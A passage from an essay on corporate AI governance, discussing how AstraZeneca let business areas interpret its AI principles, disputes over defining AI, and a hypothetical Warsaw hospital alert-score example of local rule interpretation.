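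Somebody also has to decide what the rule means in each case. AstraZeneca left much of this to its business areas because they already operated independently. Each could design its own way of governing AI as long as it fitted the published principles. Headquarters supported them with an online "playbook", an internal advisory service, a board for high-risk cases and a document that broke the principles down into more concrete statements.

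This arrangement drew on local knowledge but made common standards difficult. Research staff built many of their own AI systems and often worked with patients or their data, so they tended to think of risk as harm to patients. Commercial staff mostly used analytics software to help them sell, and thought of risk in financial or contractual terms. AstraZeneca's rules required more scrutiny for riskier systems, so two business areas could apply the same rule conscientiously and give the extra scrutiny to quite different systems.

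Staff disagreed about what counted as AI. One manager told the researchers, "We are not doing any AI projects", because his team used long-established statistical methods for its large-scale analysis. Internal auditors feared that a narrow definition would let risks go unnoticed, while some managers and statisticians feared that a broad one would add bureaucracy to systems that had worked well for years.

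AstraZeneca dealt with this by listing examples. Its rules don't cover a standard statistical test that a researcher runs while analysing data, but they do cover an automated test that helps decide which patients get which treatment in a clinical trial. Employees can use a pair of examples like this to judge cases the list doesn't mention, which is hard to do with a definition. For Warsaw, the pair might be changing the colour of the urgency label, which needs no review, and changing the score that triggers the label, which does.

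Mökander and Floridi suggest dividing the work between the centre and the business areas. The company would check compliance with laws and regulations the same way everywhere, but adapt its more open questions about risk to each area. This seems sensible, though in a multinational even the legal checks can't be identical, because laws differ between countries.

Preparing people for this role also takes time. AstraZeneca took more than six months to write its principles and another year to introduce them across the business, with about four full-time staff coordinating the work. When the auditors arrived, people in some parts of the company still had not heard of the compliance document. One of Kelley's interviewees, a bank executive in Singapore, met representatives from every country where his bank operated to find wording that would make sense in both Indonesia and London.

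There is some evidence that people close to customers can recognise a difficult case. At Microsoft, the staff who build custom systems for customers submit a good share of the Sensitive Use cases, and the company has put more money into supporting them. They evidently know about the review process, but the number of cases they should have submitted and didn't is unknown.

Local staff who interpret a group rule can also use their discretion to help the sale. The lawyers and the sales director in Warsaw were interpreting the group's condition when they turned it into a recommendation. A group that allows local changes can limit this use of discretion by asking for a short written reason for each one.

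The opposite problem is an interpreter who understands the rule but has no power to apply it. Warsaw would need someone who knows that a higher score makes some patients wait longer and who can hold back the change until Canada has tested it. A training course could provide that knowledge, but the group would have to grant the authority in writing before the hospitals started complaining about the alerts.
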